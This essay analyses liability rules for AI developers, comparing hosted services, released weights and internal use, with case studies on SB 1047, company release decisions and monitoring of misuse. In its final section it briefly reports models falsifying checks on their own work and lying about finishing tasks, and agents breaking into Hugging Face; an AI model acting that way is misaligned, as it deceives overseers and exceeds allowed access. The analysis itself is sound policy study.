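The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in a 1986 article. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. If a company worth $1 million stores chemicals that could do $20 million of damage, strict liability gives it a reason to spend only as much on precautions as it would to prevent a $1 million accident.

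Ramakrishnan thinks the worst misuse of AI could bankrupt even the richest AI companies. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, and the other is considerably more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release.

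In an invented example, a developer owns $900 billion and would earn an extra $1 billion from the more dangerous release. That release raises expected damage from $10 billion to $50 billion, but under strict liability the developer's expected liability is $9 billion either way. Under negligence, if choosing the safer release cuts the chance of being found careless from 90% to 40%, the developer saves $4.5 billion in expected liability, well above the $1 billion it gives up.

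Ramakrishnan adds that a negligence rule helps cautious people inside the company. Its chief lawyer can tell the other executives that following best practice might save the company from ruin. Under strict liability the lawyer can't make that argument, and Ramakrishnan expects businesspeople and programmers to make more of the decisions without the lawyers.

In another of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

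| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $205m |

Strict liability leads the developer to choose the basic programme, even though the comprehensive one would cost $190 million more and prevent another $1.8 billion of expected harm.

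Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or the comprehensive programme, but his figures support this only for the advanced one. If courts clear any developer that has adopted the advanced programme, the developer pays $50 million for it and owes no damages, which is less than the $60 million it would otherwise expect to lose. But it won't pay $200 million for the comprehensive programme, even for guaranteed immunity, because it can do nothing and expect to lose only $100 million. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would go back to the basic one. Negligence therefore works better than strict liability in this example, but a developer with little enough to lose will neglect safety under either rule.

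### What would a jury decide after a catastrophe?

Ramakrishnan's argument also depends on juries treating careful developers noticeably better than careless ones, which they might not do after a trillion-dollar disaster. People tend to think an event was easy to foresee once it has happened, and jurors may want somebody to pay. If the safer release in his trillion-dollar example lowers the chance of a finding of carelessness only from 99% to 95%, it saves the developer $360 million. The developer will then choose the less safe release, which earns $1 billion more, and negligence will work almost exactly like strict liability.

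Ramakrishnan proposes sending cases of crime-like behaviour by a model to a jury without further proof of carelessness, which would make this more likely. He accepts that the developer would then have only a small chance of escaping liability.

He also worries that court errors and legal costs could discourage useful releases, so he suggests that judges might dismiss many misuse claims early. Early dismissal would preserve the incentive to be careful only if the judge looked at what precautions the developer took, because a ruling that developers owe no duty protects careless developers as well as careful ones.

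Punitive damages don't help either, because they add nothing once compensation has taken everything the company owns.

A company like Meta could pay for the damage from anything short of an enormous disaster. A start-up or university laboratory that published weights could go bankrupt if it were held liable for a single attack on a hospital.

### Leaving dangerous work to small companies

A large company can reduce its potential losses by leaving dangerous work to a small one. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied this for hazards that cause disease long after exposure, when a small employer may have closed. Using a regression analysis of small firms entering the American economy between 1967 and 1980, they linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to the entry of small corporations into risky industries. They concluded that the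 incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations across the economy by roughly 20%.

That effect is surprisingly large, and Congress also tightened workplace and environmental regulation in the 1970s, which could have changed the size of firms in the same industries. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) later found that small firms were associated with more toxic releases in states with strict liability, which suggests that these firms had specialised in riskier processes. But the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, and strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of releases overall.

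Large companies can also put dangerous work in subsidiaries. Lee and Bansal examined 7,400 American businesses belonging to the 67 largest chemical groups and found that the most polluting work was mainly in subsidiaries, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. The finding doesn't show that liability was the reason.

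A 1998 Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods*, provides a better test. Under the ruling, a parent company has to pay for a subsidiary's pollution only if the parent itself ran the polluting operations or there are grounds for disregarding the legal separation between the two companies (FindLaw, *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA*). *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares subsidiaries whose parents gained protection from the ruling with other subsidiaries. Toxic emissions from the first group rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because those subsidiaries spent less on pollution control rather than because they produced more.

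Similarly, selling a plant can do little to make it safer. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2022), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, found that after environmental incidents, companies sold their most polluting plants to supply-chain or joint-venture partners that faced less pressure, and that pollution did not fall.

### Why oil companies kept their tankers

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which increased liability for spills and let states set their own rules. Twenty of the 23 coastal states put no limit on what a company might owe. Shipowners and journalists predicted that the big oil companies would leave oil shipping to poorly funded operators with bad ships.

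Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, tested this prediction with Army Corps of Engineers records on about 20 of the largest oil companies from 1982 to 1996. Their share of the crude oil shipped by water within the United States rose from 28.8% in 1989 to 62.2% in 1990, and reached two-thirds by 1996. Brooks used Britain, where the law had not changed, as a comparison. The same companies' shipments there grew by 12% in 1990 and then fell back, while their American tanker shipments grew by 114%.

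Brooks explains the result with a numerical example. An oil company that ships its own oil takes expensive precautions and expects a profit of 79. It could instead hire a carrier that can pay for only half the damage from a spill and therefore takes fewer precautions. The two companies would then expect a joint profit of 86, because victims would bear the rest of the loss. But if there is a probability q that a court will make the oil company pay what the carrier can't, the expected joint profit is 86 − 10q, so hiring the carrier is worthwhile only if q is below 70%. If the damage from a spill doubles, that threshold falls to about 57%. Heavier liability therefore discourages companies from using judgment-proof carriers, provided that courts are likely enough to make the companies pay the shortfall.

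In oil shipping, several states extended liability for spills to the owner of the cargo, and the public would probably blame the company whose oil had spilled.

However, the jump in shipments in 1990 is suspiciously sudden. The Act became law in August of that year, and the big companies' share of the American tanker fleet stayed at about 31% until 1992, then rose to 42% by 1996. Brooks attributes the delay to the cost of adding and removing ships. Some of the jump might reflect changes in which company the records listed as a ship's operator.

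Many oil companies also moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with unrelated names. Exxon renamed its shipping company Sea-River, though it denied trying to avoid liability. Subsidiaries may have let the oil companies keep control of the tankers while limiting what a spill could cost them.

### Could a lab release weights through a shell company?

Suppose an AI company trains a model and gives it to a small foundation whose only assets are a website and $1 million. The foundation publishes the weights. If the dead patient's family sues the foundation, they can recover at most $1 million, and they may not be able to bring a products liability claim against a non-profit.

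The family would then sue the lab. The Bestfoods ruling wouldn't help the lab much, because the lab trained the model itself and chose to give it to an organisation that would publish it. The family could argue that this was careless.

A subsidiary that both trained and released the model would protect its parent better. It would need a lot of money for training, but by the release it might have spent that money and given away its most valuable asset. A subsidiary that hosted the model would keep earning money, which victims could claim. Limited liability may therefore be worth more to a company that releases its weights than to one that hosts them.

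Courts can disregard a subsidiary's separate legal existence if its owner has abused that separation, but they are reluctant to do so merely because the subsidiary is short of money. Brooks describes a related rule under which a federal appeals court briefly let victims sue a company for hiring a contractor that couldn't pay damages. The court abandoned the rule in 1993.

There seems to be no known case of an AI company using a shell company to escape liability for releasing a model. Companies such as Meta and Alibaba publish models partly for reputation, so they want their names on them. But a lab worried only about lawsuits would have less reason than an oil company to keep the risky activity in-house, because an attack with downloaded weights usually isn't as easy to trace to the lab as an oil spill is to the owner of the oil.

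### Models from abroad

On 3 December 2026, the most capable downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long downloadable models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. Kimi was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American downloadable model, was 177 days behind.

Downloadable models are further behind in hacking. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had earlier estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reports that another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, turned published Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users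 into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

If the hospital's attacker had used a Chinese model, the family could sue its developer in the United States only if the court had jurisdiction, which would depend largely on the developer's dealings there. If they won, they could seize its American assets, such as payments owed by American customers. If those assets didn't cover the award, they would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. No treaty requires Chinese courts to do so. They have enforced some American judgments since 2017, but would probably be more reluctant to enforce a huge award against one of the country's leading AI companies.

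The family might instead sue an American company that distributed the model. Hugging Face, which hosts Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, would probably argue that Section 230 protects it and that it can't test everything people upload. The reasoning in *Loomis v. Amazon* would help the family, because the distributor may be the only company they can reach. A negligence claim would be strongest if the site had left a model up after learning that criminals were using it.

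Because Kimi is so large, victims may be able to sue companies other than its developer. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, about seven times as many as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, so few criminals could run it on their own machines. Most would have to rent machines or buy access from a company that runs Kimi as a service. An American company selling that access could monitor its customers much as a developer that hosts its own model can. But criminals could use a company in another country, or a smaller model.

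American liability would therefore probably change who releases weights more than what criminals can download. If Amazon stopped publishing models because of it, criminals would still have Kimi, which is almost three months ahead of Amazon's models. The developer of a weaker American model might even defeat a claim by arguing that its model did not cause the harm, because the attacker would otherwise have used Kimi.

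Ramakrishnan quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that Chinese open models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. If he is right, liability can at best delay the spread of such abilities, but the delay could still give defenders valuable months to fix flaws. They would lose that time if a leading American company released its best model for anyone to download.

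Shifting release abroad could also mean weaker safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an earlier model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the cyberattack or dangerous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it. But *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working attack code before publishing the weights. Moonshot presumably had reasons other than the risk of being sued in the United States.

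### Can insurance fill the gap?

If developers had to carry insurance, victims could collect even from a small company, and insurers would have a reason to charge more for dangerous models. But Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance won't make companies bear the cost of harm unless the law makes them liable for it.

The same problem arises when nobody can trace the harm. In the earlier invented example, an insurer covering a strictly liable developer would charge slightly less for release than for hosting, even though release was more dangerous. Weil and Arnold expect that harm will generally be traceable to particular AI systems, but this seems optimistic for altered copies of downloaded models.

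Ordinary business insurance may not cover these risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Specialist cover is available, including through Lloyd's of London, but mainly for businesses worried about mistakes by the AI tools they use.

Pollution insurance shows how quickly such a market can collapse. *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance* describes what happened after Congress passed the 1980 Superfund law on cleaning up hazardous waste. By 1983, at least a dozen insurers offered pollution cover, and more than 40 had formed a pool to share the risk. By the end of 1984, the London firms that insured these insurers had withdrawn, leaving about eight pollution insurers worldwide. Most covered small sites such as petrol stations and dry cleaners, and only two covered risks as large as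 chemical plants. AI insurers might likewise cover a clinic's chatbot but not a model that can hack into hospital computers.

Compulsory insurance worked better for oil tankers. Shipowners already had to prove they could pay for a spill, and the 1990 Act raised the minimum from $250,000 to $10 million. Most relied on clubs in which shipowners insure one another. The clubs threatened to stop covering American voyages, but Brooks found that most tanker companies stayed in the market. Some delayed meeting the new requirement by changing a ship's operator, which let them apply under the old rules. Applications rose from about 124 in a normal month to 615 in December 1994.

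The clubs based their premiums on things they could check, such as a ship's age and type, where it sailed and its owner's reputation. The insurer of a hosted model could similarly check how many people used it, require the developer to monitor those users and raise the premium after a near miss. If the insurer cancelled the policy, the developer could switch the model off.

An insurer covering released weights would have to set its price before release, without knowing how many copies people would make or how they would alter them. Someone might use a copy to cause harm years after the policy had expired. The insurer would probably demand extensive testing and a large payment in advance, and cap its payouts. Few volunteers or university laboratories could afford this, so compulsory insurance could effectively ban them from releasing models unless lawmakers exempted less dangerous ones.

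An insurance requirement would also be hard to enforce against foreign developers. The Coast Guard can keep an uninsured tanker out of an American port, but nobody checks whether the developer is insured when someone in Ohio downloads a model from a server abroad.

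## Has liability changed how AI companies release models?

No AI company seems to have said publicly that it kept a model's weights private for fear of being sued. Such a statement would be direct evidence, like the Ford executive's explanation for ending leases in New York. Most of what AI companies have done is at best consistent with a fear of lawsuits, and several of their decisions have better explanations.

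Lawsuits have had a clearer effect on how companies run their chatbots. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within days of Adam Raine's parents suing it in August 2025. That October, Character.AI, which several families were suing, said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Regulators were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause. Both companies continued to run their chatbots as hosted services.

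### What SB 1047 would have required

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to stop the largest AI models from causing catastrophes. Opponents had predicted that it would end the release of powerful models for download. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million to train. Their developers had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If there was an unreasonable risk that a model would cause or materially enable such a harm, its developer could not sell or publish it, or use it for anything beyond training, testing and complying with the law. The attack on the hospital, which killed one patient,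 would probably have been too small to count as a critical harm.

This ban would have required courts to ask whether releasing one of the largest models was careless in itself, which would have settled, for those models, the disagreement between Weil and Ramakrishnan over whether courts would ask. It would also have made it harder to avoid responsibility for a dangerous model by keeping it for internal use.

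The developer's duties extended to altered copies, which the bill called derivatives, including copies that someone had combined with other software or fine-tuned cheaply. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new model, with the same duties as the original developer. The hospital's attacker would have spent far less than that to remove the refusals, so the company that published the weights would have remained responsible for guarding against copies like his.

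(The bill's wording is muddled here. On one reading, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would have left nobody responsible for the criminal's copy. A court would probably have rejected that reading.)

A fixed spending threshold is easier to apply than the European test, which depends on what the maker foresaw. But the amount a company spends doesn't show how dangerous a model is, since a company might spend $20 million just teaching a model to translate medical records.

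The bill also required developers to be able to shut their models down promptly, but this duty covered only training and the copies they controlled. A company could therefore publish weights, which would have been impossible if the duty had extended to copies on other people's machines.

Another provision, on traceability, required developers to take reasonable care before offering a model to ensure that people could reliably attribute harm to it, and to altered copies of it, "to the extent reasonably possible". A developer of published weights might have had to add a watermark, or at least explain why no watermark would survive fine-tuning. Strict liability would need a rule like this to favour hosting, but the bill attached the rule to a duty of care instead.

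The bill would not have let victims sue under it, but it did not change their existing rights. California's attorney general could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the first penalty could have reached $10 million. The bill would also have directed courts to hold a shell company's owners liable if they had set it up to avoid liability and the arrangement would stop the state from collecting.

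### Would it have stopped open releases?

Many people expected liability under California's AI bill to discourage open releases. Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* quotes Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California: "The natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models." The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li predicted that developers would become much more hesitant to write code and collaborate. Researchers at the University of California and more than 20 other institutions thought fewer open releases would hurt their work. Meta, then the main American publisher of model weights, also opposed the bill.

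Some of the bill's supporters expected the same effect and welcomed it. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, thought the bill might substantially inhibit open-source development, because developers would worry that regulators would consider it inappropriate. He argued that the danger justified this, and that a developer should restrict access to its model if it can't be confident that the model couldn't do enormous damage in the wrong hands.

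Weil and Reason were writing about earlier drafts of SB 1047. The draft Weil discussed required developers to have a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, whereas the final bill required reasonable care. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, Anthropic was responsible for many of the last amendments. The final bill might therefore have deterred fewer releases than its critics feared.

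Warnings about withdrawal are also a way to lobby, as they were for the carmakers in New York. Open-source groups won their exemption from California's age-check law partly by warning that small projects might have to stop serving users there (Slater).

The veto meant that nobody found out which predictions were right, so they are evidence only of what informed people thought liability would do. Meta published its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, while legislators were still debating the bill, but it had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train the model, so the bill would not have applied.

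In September 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Legislators dropped SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases and its shutdown, attribution and annual audit requirements. A company can publish the weights of a dangerous model and still comply with SB 53 if it is honest about how it assessed the danger, so the law gives developers little reason to host a model instead of releasing its weights.

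### Google takes Gemma off a website

Gemma is a family of Google models whose weights anyone can download. Until November 2025, people could also use Gemma through AI Studio, a Google website for developers. Google removed it from the site after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained that Gemma had invented a rape accusation against her.

Google already faced a lawsuit over similar claims. Conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleged that its AI systems had falsely called him a child rapist, and that Gemma had done so that August (Briefly's *Defamation flap sees Google yank Gemma from AI Studio*). Blackburn raised his allegations with a Google representative at a Senate hearing, then found that Gemma also produced links to fake news articles about her, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025).

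Google said it removed Gemma from AI Studio because people who weren't developers had been asking it factual questions there, a use the company had never intended (Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*). It left the model's weights available. In a letter to Google's chief executive, Blackburn (2025) complained that developers had already built the weights into hundreds of applications, and that closing one website did not affect those applications.

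Google responded to a legal threat by withdrawing the version of Gemma that an ordinary person, or a senator's staff, could most easily try. It kept the model available for download, and Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that it also kept offering Gemma through its API. Google was therefore still hosting the model, so its response does not clearly support the view that hosting exposes a company to more liability than releasing a model for download.

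Liability could explain the episode. Google had just been sued, and a false statement on its own website is easier to blame on Google than one in somebody else's app. But a senator can embarrass a company and influence legislation even if she couldn't win a lawsuit, so politics explains the removal at least as well. Google also had little to gain from deleting the download page, because it couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

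One argument in Blackburn's letter could matter more in a future case. She put the same question to Gemini, Google's main model, and its answer contained no accusation. She concluded that Google knew how to prevent the harm and had chosen to publish a model without the safeguard. A claimant who could prove this would have evidence that a safer design was available and that the developer was careless.

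### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the American public has to tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic made its warnings public on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), where they take up 93 of 335 pages (Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). One warning is that Anthropic could suffer if its safeguards failed to prevent misuse.

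Anthropic's most specific warnings were about agents, which can have deep access to a customer's systems and run largely unsupervised for days. An agent that went wrong could delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. Anthropic warned that the liability limits in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate". It also said it is legally unsettled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else (Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*). It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses after a catastrophe (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

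This is direct evidence that Anthropic, a leading developer, considers liability for its hosted services a serious business risk, but it doesn't show that liability led the company to choose hosting. Companies also tend to mention every risk, because shareholders can sue if an important one is left out. News reports on the filing describe no warning about liability for downloadable models, which is unsurprising because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of Claude, its main model.

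If anything, the warnings about agents are a reason to release model weights. A company that published the weights and left customers to run their own agents would have no access to the customers' systems and would make fewer of the decisions that a court could blame it for. Anthropic still hosts its models. It earns its money by selling access to them and has long argued that publishing the most capable ones would be dangerous.

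### Why OpenAI published weights and Meta grew cautious

OpenAI released a downloadable model called gpt-oss in August 2025, after years of offering its best language models only through an API. Before the release, its researchers tested the model's practical knowledge of dangerous biology. The larger version scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and about the same as Chinese models that people could already download. OpenAI released the model even though the researchers concluded that doing so could add new biological risks (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

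A developer worried about negligence claims would have good reason to run such tests, so liability could explain them. The results could help OpenAI in court, because an attacker could have got similar help from a Chinese model. But they would also show a jury that the company knew of the danger, so a company thinking only about lawsuits might have kept them private. OpenAI's own safety policy had already committed it to testing for biological risks, which explains the tests even if lawsuits played no part.

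Competition is probably the best explanation for OpenAI's release of gpt-oss. In January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong downloadable model, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. He later delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests, saying that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. That would be a reason for caution even if OpenAI were not liable for any harm.

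In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that releasing Llama openly cost the company little because selling access to models wasn't its business. A year later he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Meta has since turned towards closed models.

Liability could have contributed, since Meta is rich enough to be worth suing and already faced thousands of claims over social media. But it doesn't explain the timing well, because American liability law for published weights barely changed between those two statements and SB 1047 was no longer a threat. Meta's spending on AI had risen enormously, which gave it more reason to earn money from its models and to keep rivals from copying them. Either this commercial interest or safety, the reason Zuckerberg gave, seems a more likely explanation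 than fear of lawsuits.

### Why Moonshot made its model worse at hacking

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which was still far above the previous version's 33%.

Moonshot said it wanted to limit misuse. Removing dangerous material is one of the few precautions that still work after someone else has the weights, and a court deciding whether a release was careless should count it in the developer's favor. But Moonshot had little to fear from lawsuits by American victims, who would struggle to collect damages.

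Moonshot had more to fear from the American government. In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused it of building Kimi K3 by distilling one of Anthropic's models, which means training on that model's answers. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions for distillation (The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*). Officials were also reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese downloadable models. These threats gave Moonshot a strong reason to look responsible. Government policy therefore seems a better explanation than liability, though Moonshot may simply have meant what it said.

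### What the open-weight letter asked for

On 24 July 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and dozens of other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter in favour of downloadable models. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it. They asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also wanted the law to distinguish ordinary distillation from the theft of a rival's work.

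They did not ask for protection from lawsuits or mention liability. That would be a strange omission if fear of liability were keeping many of these companies from publishing weights. Car finance companies, by contrast, campaigned openly against New York's law.

The omission isn't conclusive, because the companies had a more urgent worry. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to discourage the government from banning or limiting open models. Asking for immunity might also have looked bad while grieving families were suing AI companies. Many signatories also don't publish advanced models themselves. Nvidia sells the chips that run them and others build applications on them, so they gain from open models without being the obvious companies to sue. Google and OpenAI signed too, although they mostly offer closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines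 up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026).

The signatories conceded that altered copies are "difficult to trace or reverse". They were arguing about policy, not damages, but the dead patient's lawyers could quote the concession to show that a company that signed knew the risk. The lawyers would still have to trace the attack to that company's model.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Anthropic's website that he did not want to ban open models. He agreed that they increase competition and give customers more control, but doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, he wrote, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He added that developers can't easily monitor or withdraw open models. He proposed compulsory safety tests for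 every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. His reasons were misuse and national security, and he did not mention the risk of being sued.

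## What can overseers see and stop in each case?

Amodei is right that developers can't easily monitor or withdraw a model once they have published its weights. Other parties might also catch a problem. Regulators can inspect companies and give them orders, courts can demand evidence once somebody sues, and outside researchers can test models and publish what they find. But hosting helps the developer most, because the others can usually see or stop what happens on a hosted service only if the developer cooperates or the law forces it to.

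| Task | Hosted service | Released weights | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| See how people use the model | The developer, from its logs. Regulators, courts and researchers see what it discloses or must hand over | Whoever runs each copy. Everyone else relies on public reports | The developer, if it monitors its own staff and agents. Outsiders see almost nothing |
| Identify users | The developer, unless they use false or stolen accounts. Courts can order it to give names | Usually nobody, though police may find a user by other means | The developer |
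| Correct a fault | The developer, for every user at once. A court or regulator may be able to order it | The developer or anyone else can post a better version, but users decide whether to install it | The developer |
| Withdraw the model | The developer, or a government that orders it to | Nobody, though websites can delete their copies | The developer, unless a copy has got out |
| Reconstruct an incident | The developer, if it kept logs. A court can order it to disclose them | Police who seize the machine. Researchers can rerun the model if they know which one it was | The developer. Courts and regulators can do so only if they learn of the incident |
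| Test the model independently | Researchers can send it questions but need permission to look inside | Anyone with enough computing power | Only people the developer invites |

The column on released weights describes copies that people run for themselves. A company that runs a published model as a service can watch its own customers, much as the developer of a hosted model can.

### What Anthropic could see

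Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people the company caught misusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, for purposes including hacking, fraud and surveillance. One group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and Anthropic considers its methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. A Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic worked out that two members of this second group were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and that one member was interviewing for a job at a security company.

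Anthropic closed the accounts, used what it had learned to improve its safeguards, and shared information with the authorities and other companies when it thought this was appropriate.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That number is a poor measure of crime, because the company also bans people for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from a country where it isn't available. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* describes Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The study covered only the cases that Anthropic knew enough about to analyse thoroughly. Neither figure shows what share of misuse the company catches, since nobody can count the cases it missed.

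Hosting also lets a government have a model withdrawn quickly, which no government could do once the weights were published. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of an alleged way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everybody that day, saying it had no other way to comply, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026).

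### What monitoring misses

A customer's program gains access to a hosted model by sending a secret code called an API key. Anthropic found that a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to attack European political parties and media organisations for a month in spring 2026. The attacks yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist's requests were mixed in with those of the customers who owned the keys. Checking the identity of everyone who opens an account wouldn't have prevented the attacks, because the activist didn't need to open one.

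Detection can also come too late for the victims. The group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage had taken more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency.

Even a quick ban may not end an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that these operations are seldom confined to one platform and sometimes use several AI models, so each developer may see only part of the activity. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian propaganda campaign in Latin America that had set up a fake research centre and recruited local people. The recruits apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and they wrote much of the campaign's material themselves (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They could presumably continue this work without ChatGPT.

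A developer keeps its control only as long as it keeps the weights secure. Ramakrishnan warns that insiders or hostile governments could steal them, which would leave the developer with no more control over the stolen copy than if it had published the model. One criminal group that wanted access to an unreleased Claude model attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, though it never got the model.

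Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 didn't involve a malicious user. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI still controlled them and had every power in the table's last column. Those powers helped the company investigate the attack but didn't prevent it.

### Who checks the developer?

Most of what outsiders know about the misuse of Claude comes from Anthropic, which chose the cases it considered most notable. Its descriptions may be accurate, but a regulator can't tell from these cases whether the company's monitoring is good.

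Independent testers are also in a weak position. Ramakrishnan points out that they depend on developers' voluntary cooperation for access, so they have a strong reason not to upset the developers. Former employees of the big AI companies founded many of the leading testing organisations, and he thinks it reasonable to suppose that many of their staff still own shares in those companies. He expects some of the same reluctance from academics, who depend on the industry in other ways. As a result, an injured person may struggle to find a qualified expert willing to testify against a developer in court.

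Outsiders know least about internal use. Ramakrishnan cites a 2026 report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, in which developers described models that had falsified checks on their own work and lied about finishing tasks. METR learned this because the companies answered its questionnaire. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues warn in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, with wide permissions, without regulators knowing. California alleges that OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public. If that is true, it suggests the worry is realistic.

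Courts can force a company to hand over its records, but somebody has to be hurt first, and to know whom to sue.

Monitoring also reduces ordinary users' privacy. A company that looks for hackers among its customers' messages may also read a rival's unreleased code or a patient's questions about an embarrassing illness. Solaiman and colleagues list surveillance among the drawbacks of APIs, particularly for people who enter sensitive or proprietary data. Governments can also obtain the records. US agencies can ask Anthropic to preserve a user's data for 90 days, and can use national security law to request the contents of conversations. Anthropic received fewer than 100 national security letters, orders and directives in 2024, so such requests seem to be rare in the United States. A government that persecutes its critics could use these records much more.

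### What release gives to outsiders

Anyone can check a developer's claims about a published model. Researchers don't need the developer's permission to run their own tests, and they can't lose access for publishing an unflattering result. They can also study the numbers inside the model to learn why it behaves as it does.

Published weights make it easier to repeat a test, because the file stays the same. A developer can change a hosted model without notice, so a researcher who gets a dangerous answer in March may be unable to get it again in April. If a downloaded model had encouraged a teenager to harm himself, and his family still had the copy, an expert witness could run it and show a jury how it responded. With a hosted model, the family would have the logs but might need the developer's help to rerun the version he had used.

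Running their own copy of a model also makes users somewhat less dependent on the developer. A hospital can keep the version it has tested, and nobody outside can switch that version off. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it cut off American customers whom the government's order did not cover. A hospital that rents its computing power could also move to another supplier without changing models.

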